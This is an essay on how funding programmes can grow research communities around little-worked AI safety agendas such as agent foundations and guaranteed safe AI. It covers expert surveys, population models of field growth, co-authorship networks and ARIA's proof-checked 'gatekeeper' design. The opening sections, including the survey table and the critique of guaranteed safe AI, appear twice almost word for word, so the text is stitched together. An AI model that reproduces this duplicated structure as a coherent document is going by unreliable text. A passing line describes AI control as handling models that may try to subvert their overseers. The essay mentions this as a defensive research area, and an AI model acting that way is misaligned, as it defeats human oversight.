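# Building a research community around an unpopular AI safety agenda through a dedicated program

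## Why some safety agendas have few researchers, and what a program is

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing large, unintended harm. Much of it is called alignment research, which tries to make a system pursue the goals its designers or users actually have, rather than similar goals that training happened to produce. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field, sorts it into several dozen lines of work, many with their own premises about what could go wrong and what would count as a solution.

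An agenda is a set of research questions and methods based on one idea of how to make AI safe. Mechanistic interpretability is a popular one. Its researchers reverse engineer trained neural networks, whose inner workings no engineer designed by hand. They split a network into components, describe the computation each component seems to carry out, then alter the component to check whether the network's behaviour changes as the description implies. Roughly 100 to 200 people worked on this in 2025.

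Agent foundations is unpopular only in the sense that few researchers work on it, whether or not others are right to avoid it. Its researchers start from mathematics and philosophy rather than from any particular AI system, and study what it means for something to have goals, or to reason about a world that it is part of. Its groups are tiny. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* puts one of them at between one and ten full-time researchers, and the group replied that its average for the year was about two. These counts probably miss some people, since Arb Research concedes that its catalogue mostly captures problems that researchers can already write papers about, but even a generous correction would leave a very large gap between the two agendas.

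### Why an agenda stays small

The simplest explanation is that people who know the subject think the agenda will fail. Guaranteed safe AI, which seeks checkable, quantitative guarantees that a system's behaviour meets a formal specification, has such critics. One of them, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, attended the workshop that drafted its founding paper and was offered co-authorship. Commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the agenda, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and said it was "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Hatfield-Dodds added that a demonstration project would be welcome, even if it meant losing a bet.

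How common such doubts are is harder to say. The best available numbers come from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, who collected ratings from 53 experts between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents scored research areas from 1 to 5 on importance and on tractability, where tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Multiplying the two averages gave a ranking of the 76 areas with enough answers. These are five of them:

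| Research area | Raters | Importance | Tractability | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures (includes guaranteed safe AI) | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 11 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |
| Embedded agency (part of agent foundations) | 11 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 59 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (part of interpretability) | 6–7 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 60 |

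Experts rated the unpopular areas well below practical monitoring work. But they rated circuit analysis, which is close to the core of mechanistic interpretability, about the same as embedded agency. If expert doubt alone decided where people work, the two areas would have similar numbers of researchers, and they don't.

I would not lean hard on the ranks, though.

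## Why some safety agendas have few researchers, and what a program is

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from doing large harm that nobody intended. Much of it is called alignment research, which tries to make a system pursue the goals its designers or users have, rather than slightly different goals that training happened to produce. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field, sorts this work into several dozen lines of work, many with their own premises about what could go wrong and what would count as a solution.

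An agenda is a set of research questions and methods based on one idea of how to make AI safe. Mechanistic interpretability is a popular one. Engineers don't design the inner workings of a neural network by hand, so researchers reverse engineer them after training. They split the network into components, describe the computation each component seems to carry out, then alter the component to check whether the network's behaviour changes as the description predicts. Roughly 100 to 200 people worked on this in 2025.

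Agent foundations is unpopular in the sense that few researchers work on it, whether or not others are right to avoid it. Its researchers start from mathematics and philosophy rather than a particular AI system, and study what it means for something to have goals or to reason about a world that includes itself. Its groups are tiny. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* estimated that one had between one and ten full-time researchers, and the group replied that its average for the year was about two. Such counts probably miss some people, since Arb Research acknowledges that its catalogue mostly captures problems that people can already write papers about. Even a generous correction would leave a large gap between the two agendas.

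### Why an agenda stays small

The simplest explanation is that people who know the subject think the agenda will fail. Guaranteed safe AI, which seeks checkable, quantitative guarantees that a system's behaviour meets a formal specification, has such critics. One of them, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, attended the workshop where its founding paper was drafted and was offered co-authorship. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the agenda, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and said it was "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Hatfield-Dodds added that a demonstration project would be welcome, even if it meant losing a bet.

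How common such doubts are is harder to say. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, collected ratings from 53 experts between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents scored research areas from 1 to 5 on importance and on tractability, where tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Multiplying the two averages gave a ranking of the 76 areas with enough answers. These are five of them:

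| Research area | Raters | Importance | Tractability | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures (includes guaranteed safe AI) | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 11 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |
| Embedded agency (part of agent foundations) | 11 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 59 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (part of interpretability) | 6–7 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 60 |

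Experts rated the unpopular areas well below practical monitoring work. But they rated circuit analysis, which is close to the core of mechanistic interpretability, almost the same as embedded agency. These two areas have clearly different numbers of researchers, so expert doubt alone doesn't decide where people work.

The ranks are not very reliable, though. With about ten raters per area, one or two different answers could move an area several places. Respondents also rated only the fields they had picked as their own expertise, and O'Brien and colleagues had invited many of them because they had written papers in those fields, so the people rating the theoretical areas were probably sympathetic to them. For verifiable architectures, the spread of the answers is more informative than the average, because experts disagreed more than on any other area. The variance of the twelve experts'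 tractability scores was 2.97, a standard deviation of about 1.7 on a scale four points wide. A spread that large requires some experts to strongly agree that the money would help and others to strongly disagree.

The doubters may be right, in which case researchers have good reason to avoid the agenda, and a program that recruited them would draw capable people into a dead end. Whoever proposes a program therefore needs a reason beyond the shortage of researchers to think the agenda could work.

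An agenda can also lose people because progress on it is hard to see. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, illustrates this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it internally represents even when its sensors have been fooled. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she has no way to make progress on it, and moves to governance work. Bob gets some toy results, so he continues and his funders keep funding him. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Funders can measure output far more easily than importance, and across many researchers the field drifts toward problems that yield output. Wentworth also describes a psychological version,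 in which a newcomer glimpses the hard problem, fails to find a starting point within seconds, and turns back to something easier without quite noticing.

This is a thought experiment, and one reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is correct prioritisation by tractability. Wentworth grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. But the mechanism works in either case, so an agenda's size is weak evidence for or against its worth. The survey lends some support to a milder version of the claim. Experts gave eliciting latent knowledge 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, and O'Brien and colleagues list it among the areas that probably need larger research programs lasting several years.

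Researchers also have to make a living. A doctoral student needs papers at recognised conferences and then a job. Of the 2,328 safety papers that an automated count found at the three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and mid-2026, 657 dealt with interpretability and 27 with agent foundations. An agenda with few conference papers can still offer jobs. AI control, which designs ways to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers, had only nine papers in the same count, yet AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute employ people to work on it. Arb Research roughly estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting the behaviour of models through training, mostly at the large AI companies, which have commercial reasons to pay for it.

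Agent foundations lacks both the venues and the employers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that first set out the agenda, more or less declared defeat, and many outsiders took its pessimism as a judgment on the whole approach. A student who finds the questions fascinating may still reasonably conclude that working on them would be a poor career choice.

Some agendas require knowledge that most machine-learning researchers never acquired. Wentworth thinks the hardest alignment problems require someone at roughly the level of a physics postdoc. He blames the shortage of such people on the field's reliance on university student clubs, which mostly bring in undergraduates. After trying to train people, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. The same reviewer says Wentworth gets checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of scholars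 at MATS, a large mentoring program for new safety researchers.

Guaranteed safe AI draws on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, and on versions of probability theory that allow for ignorance about the probabilities themselves. Many people with that training work in other parts of academia and may never have heard that anyone wants to apply it to AI risk.

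Why an agenda has few researchers matters because the remedies differ. If qualified people exist but don't know about the agenda, someone has to find them. If they know about it but can't afford to switch, they need salaries. If results come slowly, they need a funder who will wait. None of these remedies will help an agenda that cannot work. These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside, because in all of them the agenda has few people, few papers and little money.

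### What a program adds

A program is an organised effort with its own staff, budget and term that recruits and supports people for a chosen agenda. A single grant only pays a particular person or group for work they have proposed, so it depends on an applicant who already wants to do that work and knows how.

A prize pays only after someone succeeds, so entrants bear the cost and risk until then. This works better for a well-defined problem with many capable people already working near it than for a slow theoretical agenda. Winning also doesn't provide a job for the following year. A public appeal costs almost nothing and can reach people no funder would have thought of. Wentworth's essay is partly such an appeal, calling for people with a physicist's level of skill and suggesting a community mostly separate from the existing field. A physicist persuaded by it would still have to find a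 salary, a problem of the right size and someone to talk to.

A program can use grants, prizes and appeals, but it differs from them in having staff whose continuing job is to notice what is missing and supply it, whether that is a reading list, a workshop, a mentor or a second year of pay. They can also change direction when the original plan stops making sense.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is the larger of the two main cases. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a UK public funder whose programme directors choose and direct speculative research. It launched the programme in 2024 to pursue guaranteed safe AI and has backed it with £59 million. In May 2026 ARIA published a new thesis for the programme, with a broader set of mathematical tools and a focus on cybersecurity, because frontier AI had advanced faster than its staff projected.

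The other case is PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, which ran its first summer fellowship in 2022. The fellowship brought researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy to work with experienced alignment researchers for three months. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt.

The two cases are not fully independent. Nora Ammann, who helped found PIBBSS, has worked on Safeguarded AI since before it began and is now its programme director. If both did well, that might be partly because she is an unusually capable organiser, and a funder elsewhere could not count on finding another.

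### From the first money to independent growth

Every program of this kind relies on a chain of events. The program pays for recruits, who produce the first results. Those results attract researchers whom the program did not recruit and does not pay. Once enough of these researchers are working on the agenda, other funders have research to support, and their money brings in more recruits without the founder's help.

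The people at the start of the chain form a seeded community, meaning researchers who work on an agenda largely because a program brought them in or pays them. Outsiders can easily mistake a seeded community for a thriving field because it holds workshops, publishes papers, and keeps growing as long as its budget grows.

Any step in this chain can fail. Recruits may take the stipend and go back to their old subject, as someone in Alice's position well might. They may stay but produce results that interest only other members of the program. Or outsiders may admire the results but see no job at the end of a doctorate on the topic, so the early obstacle to a career in the agenda returns at a later stage.

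AI safety as a whole has gone through something like the full sequence. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences had a link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. By 2026, 150 of 954 did, so most of the growth came from researchers without such links. Early funding was not the only cause of this growth, because powerful chatbots arrived in the meantime and would have drawn many researchers to the subject anyway. The organisers of a program for an unpopular agenda cannot count on similar luck.

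The links also don't always come in order, and funding can arrive before many researchers do. The learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and what it would take to align them, has had support from at least four funders, including ARIA. Yet only about three people worked on it in 2025.

Attracting independent recruits is therefore the hardest step for a program. It can hire people, give them time and publicise their findings, but nobody it pays to join counts as independent, because they become part of the seeded community.

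## When a research community can sustain itself

A community needs funding as well as independent recruits. It is self-sustaining if, after its founding program ends, it can replace the researchers who leave and pay the ones who remain. A funder can't observe this while the program is running, but can look for five signs of it.

| Sign | What to count | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits who arrive without the program | People who began work on the agenda in the past year with no stipend, course or introduction from the program | Newcomers whom colleagues invited but the program pays |
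| Senior people who train others | Researchers who have brought at least one other person to the point of independent work | Supervisors whose students all leave the agenda |
| Jobs outside the program | Posts whose salary would continue if the program closed tomorrow | University posts that run on the program's grants |
| Several independent funders | Funders who chose the agenda on their own judgement, with their own money | Several grantmakers who spend one donor's money |
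| Work that outsiders cite | Papers by people outside the community that use one of its results | Passing mentions in lists of related work |

A research community needs both recruits and money to sustain itself, and plenty of one can't make up for a lack of the other. Independent recruits and experienced supervisors are evidence that the community can replace people who leave. Outside jobs and funders are evidence that somebody would pay its researchers. Citations are indirect evidence of both, because people who already use a community's results are likely to join it or to support hiring someone from it.

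How many recruits are enough depends on how many researchers leave.

### A population model

Suppose that N researchers work on an agenda this year. Over the next year a fraction *a* of them leave, each of them brings in *b* new researchers on average without the program's help, and the program brings in P more. Then:

next year's researchers = N(1 − a + b) + P

A doctoral student who joins a supervisor already working on the agenda counts toward *b* if a university pays, and toward P if the program pays. It is harder to judge which of the program's entrants would have come anyway.

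When the program ends, *P* becomes zero, and each year's total is the previous total times (1 − *a* + *b*). The community lasts only if *b* is at least *a*. If *b* is smaller, the multiplier is below 1 and the community shrinks toward zero, however large it was.

Suppose P = 10, a = 0.25 and b = 0.15. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real agenda. A community that starts with no researchers has 10 after one year, 41 after five and 65 after ten. It levels off at 100, which is P divided by (a − b). At that size, 25 people leave each year, existing researchers bring in 15, and the program brings in 10. If the program then closes, the community shrinks by 10% a year and halves in under seven years.

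To sustain itself, a research community needs as many independent arrivals as departures. At the plateau, only 15 people arrive without the program for every 25 who leave. The average researcher stays four years and brings in 0.15 people a year, which makes 0.6 successors. A funder who read that 60% of new researchers were independent would probably overestimate how well the community was doing.

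Growth during the program is also a poor guide to whether the community can sustain itself. A five-year program with these numbers could report more researchers every year, but five years after it closed, the 41 people would be down to 24. Doubling *P* would double every figure without changing the rate of decline. Lowering *a* from 0.25 to 0.15 or raising *b* from 0.15 to 0.25 would stop the decline, so in this model keeping people for longer helps as much as recruiting more of them.

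The seven-year half-life is also optimistic, because *a* would probably rise and *b* would probably fall when the program closed. Some researchers would lose their salaries, and supervisors would have less to offer students. If *a* rose to 0.40 and *b* fell to 0.05, again as an illustration, the community would halve in about 19 months.

### When money runs out before recruits do

The equation so far assumes that everyone who wants to work on the agenda can do so. Now suppose there are only K paid posts, and nobody works on the agenda for long without one. Next year's total is then the smaller of K and N(1 − a + b) + P.

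With 60 posts and the same illustrative rates, the community fills every post in the ninth year. From then on, 15 people leave each year and 19 candidates compete to replace them, 9 brought in by existing researchers and 10 by the program. Four candidates a year don't get a post. Doubling the program's intake would raise that number to 14 and leave the community at 60 members.

A funder who looked only at headcount could easily mistake a shortage of posts for a loss of interest in the agenda, and pay for more outreach when the money should go to salaries. Counting the qualified applicants who didn't get a post would distinguish the two. Over time, a shortage of posts can also reduce recruitment, since students notice what happened to the people a few years ahead of them.

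The limit matters even more when the program ends. Suppose recruitment is healthy, with *b* = 0.30 and *a* = 0.25, but the program pays for 40 of the 60 posts. When it closes, the community falls to 20 people and stays there, although more than enough people want to join. If universities instead pay for all 60 posts but *b* is still 0.15, no one loses a salary, yet the community shrinks to 54 people after one year and 49 after two. The universities presumably fill the empty posts with people who work on something else.

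### What researchers have measured in real fields

Scholars have fitted more complex versions of this arithmetic to the histories of scientific fields. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) describes one model that tracks several subfields at once and includes researchers who move between them. Such a model would suit AI safety, where a person who leaves one agenda may well join a related one.

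*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) provides the most useful estimates for a funder. It uses publication databases to count how many people had published in each of six fields by each year, and fits those counts with a model from epidemiology, in which an idea spreads somewhat as an infection does. People start as potential recruits, spend a period learning, become adopters who publish and can teach others, and eventually stop. The model's reproductive number is the average number of people one adopter recruits while nearly all the potential recruits are still available. It corresponds to *b* divided by *a*, which was 0.6 in the example above.

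| Field | Recruits per adopter | Learning period (years) | Active period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prions and scrapie | 1.9 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| H5N1 influenza | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Cosmic strings | 2.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Quantum computing | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 9.7 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Cosmological inflation | 64 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

All six reproductive numbers are above 1, so in the model each field could grow through its own recruitment. This is only limited encouragement for a new agenda, because all six fields had already grown to at least a thousand or so authors, and the sample contains no agenda that failed to attract anyone. The reproductive number also describes the start of a field, and recruitment slows as fewer potential recruits remain. The figure of 64 for inflation deserves little weight, because Bettencourt and colleagues note that the fit depends only weakly on how often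 adopters convert others.

In the fitted model, a carbon nanotube researcher recruited about one person a year and stayed active for ten years, while a cosmic-string researcher recruited more than four times as fast but stayed active for only about seven months. The nanotube researcher therefore recruited almost four times as many people in total. This supports the simple model's point about retention, although the seven-month figure probably reflects many authors who published once and moved on.

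If newcomers need between 1.4 and 5 years of learning before they publish and can recruit others, a three-year program may end before anyone can measure *b*. The simple equation leaves out both this delay and the supply of potential recruits. In the model, that supply was between 138 and 469 new people a year for three of the fields (cosmic strings, prions and H5N1). Universities train those people whether or not anyone runs a program, but an agenda that needs an unusual mix of skills may have a far smaller supply.

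The history of quantum computing is a reason not to give up on a field early. Its literature began in the late 1960s and grew very slowly for more than twenty years. Bettencourt and colleagues fit a model to this history very closely by letting the pool of potential recruits start growing in 1990, although they note that other versions, such as one with longer learning periods, might also work. In the mid-1990s, new algorithms showed that a quantum computer could do certain tasks much faster than an ordinary one, and many more researchers joined. Someone who measured *b* in 1985 would have correctly concluded that recruitment was weak, but would have learned little about whether the field's questions were good.

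### How far the estimates apply to a few dozen people

An earlier study, *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005), covers communities closer in size to one built around an unpopular safety agenda. It examines the spread of Feynman diagrams, drawings that physicists use to organise long calculations about particles. The researchers went page by page through the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union, counting the authors who used the diagrams in the first six to eight years of their spread.

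They then fitted three models to the same counts. For the United States, a model with no learning period gave a reproductive number of about 12. Adding a learning period raised it to 38, and adding a rival group of sceptics lowered it to 18. All three curves followed the data fairly closely, with an average error of 1.5 to 2.8 authors per point. So even with good historical records, the estimate can triple depending on the choice of model, which the data barely constrain. Six years of data were also too few to determine whether the adopters or the sceptics would win in the long run, so the researchers had to restrict the model to the outcome they already knew.

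Chance adds to the problem in a small group. Suppose a program keeps a group at 30 people, a quarter of whom leave each year. If the group could replace itself, it would attract about 15 independent recruits in two years. If *b* were 0.15, it would attract about 9. Random variation of three or four people either way would be normal, so the two situations could easily look the same. After four years the expected figures are 30 and 18, which are easier to tell apart. This calculation also understates the problem, because it treats arrivals as unrelated to one another. In practice, four students can arrive with one new professor or leave when one lab closes.

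A funder of a small agenda is therefore better off finding out how each person joined, and why any of them left, than fitting a curve. The history of Feynman diagrams also supports this. In the early years, physicists almost always learned the technique from someone who already used it, and Soviet physicists began to adopt it at a rate comparable to that in the other two countries only after long visits with American colleagues became possible in 1955. A funder may learn more about a young agenda from the number of people able and willing to teach it than from the number of its papers.

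### When collaborators form one network

A co-authorship network can show whether researchers work together, which a headcount can't. It links two authors if they have written a paper together. A field usually starts as separate clusters, each perhaps a single laboratory. Later the clusters may join, until a chain of co-authors connects most people in the field.

*The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008) followed this process in eight fields. It fitted the formula links = A × authors^α, where A and α are constants for each field. If α is above 1, the average author has more collaborators as the field grows. In seven of the fields, α was between 1.05 and 1.38. At 1.38, doubling the number of authors means about 30% more links per author. The exception was research on cold fusion, the disputed claim to have produced nuclear fusion at around room temperature. That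 field had 1,637 authors and an α of 0.99, and its clusters never joined.

Ackermann (2006) groups cold fusion with polywater, a supposed new form of water, as cases in which an exciting report quickly drew in many scientists but publication died out because the finding didn't hold up. A rush of new researchers after a well-publicised launch is therefore weak evidence that a community will last. It is better evidence if they start to build on each other's work.

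The clusters don't join at any typical size. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) looked at nine fields and found that the number of authors at the joining point ranged from 18 for H5N1 influenza to 6,285 for sustainability science, with 114 for inflation and 171 for quantum computing. Bettencourt and Kaiser argue that the networks all join in mathematically similar ways, but that doesn't tell a funder how many authors a new agenda will have when its clusters join. The counts also depend heavily on the search. Their earlier report found 25,464 authors on carbon nanotubes up to 2005, and the later paper found 4,190 up to 2011.

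In *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, Citron and Way (2018) ran a broader test. They used software to sort 189,000 physics preprints into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, without any information about the authors, and then drew the coauthor network for each topic. Authors formed one dense network in 22 topics, a loose one in 17, and none in 9 (these counts add up to 48, not 50). A field can exist without such a network, since in some subjects groups rarely write papers together. Ten experimental topics looked much better connected in a database that covered them more fully. When Citron and Way removed links that a pair of authors had not renewed within two or five years, large networks formed far more slowly or not at all, because many of the links had lapsed.

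For a few dozen researchers I would treat this measure as close to useless on its own.

A program can connect twenty people at once by funding a position paper that they all sign. Repeated collaboration between groups that no longer share a grant would be more convincing evidence that the community can sustain itself.

### Mullins's stages

The sociologist Nicholas Mullins studied how such groups form by looking at relationships among their members. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, examined the phage group, researchers who used viruses that infect bacteria to study how genes work and who helped found molecular biology. As Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, explains, Mullins traced four kinds of tie: serious discussion of current research, joint papers, training, and work in the same laboratory. From these he derived four stages:

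- In the normal stage, a few people think about a problem in a similar way but may not know each other.
- In the network stage, pairs and trios talk regularly, work together and start to recruit.
- In the cluster stage, three or more researchers with doctorates gather with their students at one or a few institutions, and outsiders have a name for them.
- In the specialty stage, institutions regularly train and hire people for roles that belong to the field.

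A research community comes close to sustaining itself only at the specialty stage. A cluster can look impressive and still depend on personal contacts and a few key figures, and a program that pays for an office, a seminar and some students can produce most of a cluster's outward features. Mullins thought most groups never affect the course of science.

The phage group also had trouble recruiting. In the early 1940s Max Delbrück, one of its leaders, realised that ordinary university teaching wouldn't supply enough students soon enough to keep up the momentum of the first discoveries. According to Johnston, in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, Delbrück first organised a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in 1945 to fill this gap. More than 40% of the group were physicists. Turnover was high (*a* was large in the population model), and most of the earliest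 members left, but the group lasted because it kept attracting and training new people.

The stages are more a description of one successful case than a tested theory. Harvey objects that people identified the phage group as a group only in hindsight, that a historian can fit the scheme to almost any discipline by choosing whom to include, and that Mullins's account of sociology at Chicago is seriously inaccurate. He adds that Mullins never examined how money and jobs reach researchers, which funders need to know. Murray (1994) used a better design in *Theory Groups and the Study of Language in North America*, testing a version of the theory on the history of linguistics and including theorists around whom no group formed. Murray ended by simplifying the model. It seems reasonable to keep the distinction between a cluster and a specialty without expecting every agenda to pass through the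 stages in order.

### Hard cases

Imagine a community of 200 researchers that has plenty of independent recruits, but in which one foundation pays 160 of the salaries. If the foundation's money is the founding program, the community is not self-sustaining, because only 40 posts would outlast the program. If the program ended years ago and the foundation later chose the agenda on its own judgement, the community meets the definition of self-sustaining, because it has replaced its people and found someone to pay them. It still depends on a single funder, though, and a funder should report both facts. Having several funders doesn't guarantee safety either, since the learning-theoretic agenda has had several and is still tiny.

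A group of six tenured professors at different universities needs few recruits to sustain itself. If each has a thirty-year career, one leaves about every five years, so the group needs only one successor in that time, and most of their students can go into other work without endangering it. Six people may be too few to make much progress, but they are enough for the group to survive. However, the posts belong to the universities, so when a professor retires, the department may hire someone in a more fashionable area. A tenured professor can also change subject at any time. Permanent posts protect an agenda for one generation, but it can take decades to find out whether new professors will continue it.

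The most difficult case is an agenda that is absorbed into mainstream work under another name. In Mullins's account, successful clusters end this way because their students find jobs elsewhere and the group loses its separate identity. Few biologists today would call themselves members of the phage group, but its approach helped shape molecular biology. A funder who counted only people using the old name would conclude that the group had collapsed.

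Citations can fail in the same way. Bettencourt and colleagues had to count uses of Feynman diagrams by hand because early authors often cited the founding papers without using the diagrams, and by the early 1950s the technique was so ordinary that many used it without citing the papers. To follow an agenda that has been absorbed into its field, someone has to read the work and check which of the agenda's questions and methods it contains.

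For a safety agenda, the questions matter more than the methods. The agenda is self-sustaining if researchers elsewhere keep trying to answer its questions with their own recruits and money, even if nobody remembers its name. If chip designers adopted proof tools written for guaranteed safe AI, but nobody used the tools to set limits on what an AI system may do, the program would have been useful to engineering, though the safety agenda would have died out.

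## Deciding whether an agenda deserves a program: guaranteed safe AI

A funder who is only considering a program can't count independent recruits or outside jobs, because there is no community yet. It can still answer four questions in writing before it spends anything:

- Why do so few people work on the agenda?
- What would have to be true for it to succeed?
- Which of the obstacles would money remove?
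- What finding would end the program?

The last answer is the hardest to write once a program has staff and recruits. By then, most of the people who understand the program well have jobs that depend on it, and they will find it hard to agree that a disappointing result was decisive.

Guaranteed safe AI is a good agenda to try these questions on because its supporters described what they wanted to build in unusual detail, and well-informed critics answered them in public.

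### What the agenda proposes

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the agenda's founding paper, builds a safety guarantee from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification within the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check.

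Suppose an AI controller runs the pump that fills a water tank. Once a minute it reads the water level and switches the pump on or off. The specification requires the level to stay between 2 and 8 metres. In the world model, the pump adds 0.5 metres a minute when it is on, customers draw off between 0.1 and 0.3 metres a minute, and the sensor is accurate to within 0.1 metres.

The model gives a range for demand but no probabilities within that range. This is Knightian uncertainty, as opposed to Bayesian uncertainty, where every possibility has a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both.

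With these numbers, the level rises by 0.2 to 0.4 metres a minute when the pump is on and falls by 0.1 to 0.3 when it is off. The verifier has to prove that the controller always switches the pump on when the sensor reads below 2.4 and off when it reads above 7.5. The rest of the certificate has three cases:

- If the true level is below 2.3, the sensor reads below 2.4, so the pump is on and the level rises, to 2.7 at most.
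- If the true level is above 7.6, the sensor reads above 7.5, so the pump is off and the level falls, to 7.3 at the lowest.
- If the true level is anywhere from 2.3 to 7.6, the controller may do either. The level falls by at most 0.3 or rises by at most 0.4, so it stays between 2 and 8.

A tank that starts within its bounds is therefore still within them a minute later, and every minute after that, for as long as the model holds. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can do it. Engineers can let an AI system they don't trust search for the proof, because a wrong proof will fail the check.

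The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, an ε of one in a million per minute gives a lower bound of about 99.9% over a day but only about 59% over a year. This is one reason to certify a system for a short period and then verify it again.

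The word "guarantee" also covers claims of very different strength. The strongest is a proof that failure is impossible within the model, followed by a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept some estimates that would converge on the right answer given unlimited computing power. An operator who has to stop the computation after a week may not know how far off such an estimate is.

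### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, set out a way to build such systems in ARIA's original thesis of February 2024. It uses frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, to construct a "gatekeeper" that lets another AI system operate only within agreed limits. The workflow has roughly four steps:

1. Frontier models help human experts write the world model and the specification, drawing on scientific papers and data. People review every change, much as programmers review each other's code.
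2. Engineers adapt a powerful model into a controller that does the task and is also easy to verify.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and writes the certificate.
4. A small program, itself formally verified, checks the certificate. The controller goes into use only if the certificate passes.

The resulting guarantee would cover every plausible starting condition and keep the probability of an unsafe outcome below a set limit. One specification in the thesis requires the probability that the AI controller harms anyone who would have been fine if it had done nothing to be below one in 10,000. AI companies instead test a model on a finite set of questions and ask skilled users to provoke it into bad behaviour. Dalrymple complains that when such tests find no problem, they give little assurance about the prompts nobody tried.

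The requirements for success depend on how much ARIA wanted to achieve. Its modest goal was to demonstrate the approach in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials more efficiently, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. That requires one good model, one adequate specification, a proof and a willing operator.

The most ambitious version of ARIA's plan needs a worldwide scientific consensus that the approach is feasible, that it could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI, that this would take less than 15 years, and that it would yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. In a simplified game-theoretic model, rival developers would then each do best by agreeing to follow the safer path. If each of these four claims independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would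 be one in sixteen. But ARIA considered the programme worthwhile even if only one of its three main demonstrations succeeded.

### Why so few people worked on it

According to ARIA, research was lacking because most people thought quantitative guarantees either wouldn't work or would take too long and offer too little compared with using frontier models directly.

Taken at face value, this is a reason not to fund the agenda, since it means that informed people had considered it and expected it to fail. ARIA had to believe that they were wrong, or that many of them had never looked closely. The second is plausible because many researchers trained in formal verification work in fields far from AI safety. But any founder of an unpopular program would want to believe this, so it helps to know whether researchers ever neglect good opportunities for long.

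They do, at least in biomedicine. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened to small research fields after a leading scientist died. It covered 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. For each paper these scientists had led in their last five years, an algorithm found papers by any author on closely related topics. Each set of related papers counted as one subfield, for a total of 3,076.

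Azoulay and colleagues compared these with 31,142 subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. They matched the two groups on the journal and year of the original paper, its number of authors, its citations and the scientist's age. Publication rates in the two groups followed similar paths until the deaths. Afterwards, papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Total output rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance.

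The additional papers were unusually good, if citations are a fair guide. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not increase. Many of the newcomers came from other fields, and the growth came from papers that cited nothing from within the subfield. So outsiders had stayed away from valuable work they could have done while the star was alive.

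Direct obstruction doesn't seem to explain this, since fewer than 1% of the stars sat on a grant review panel of the US National Institutes of Health. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a star. They also found suggestive evidence that fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's collaborators formed a tight network or controlled access to funding and journals.

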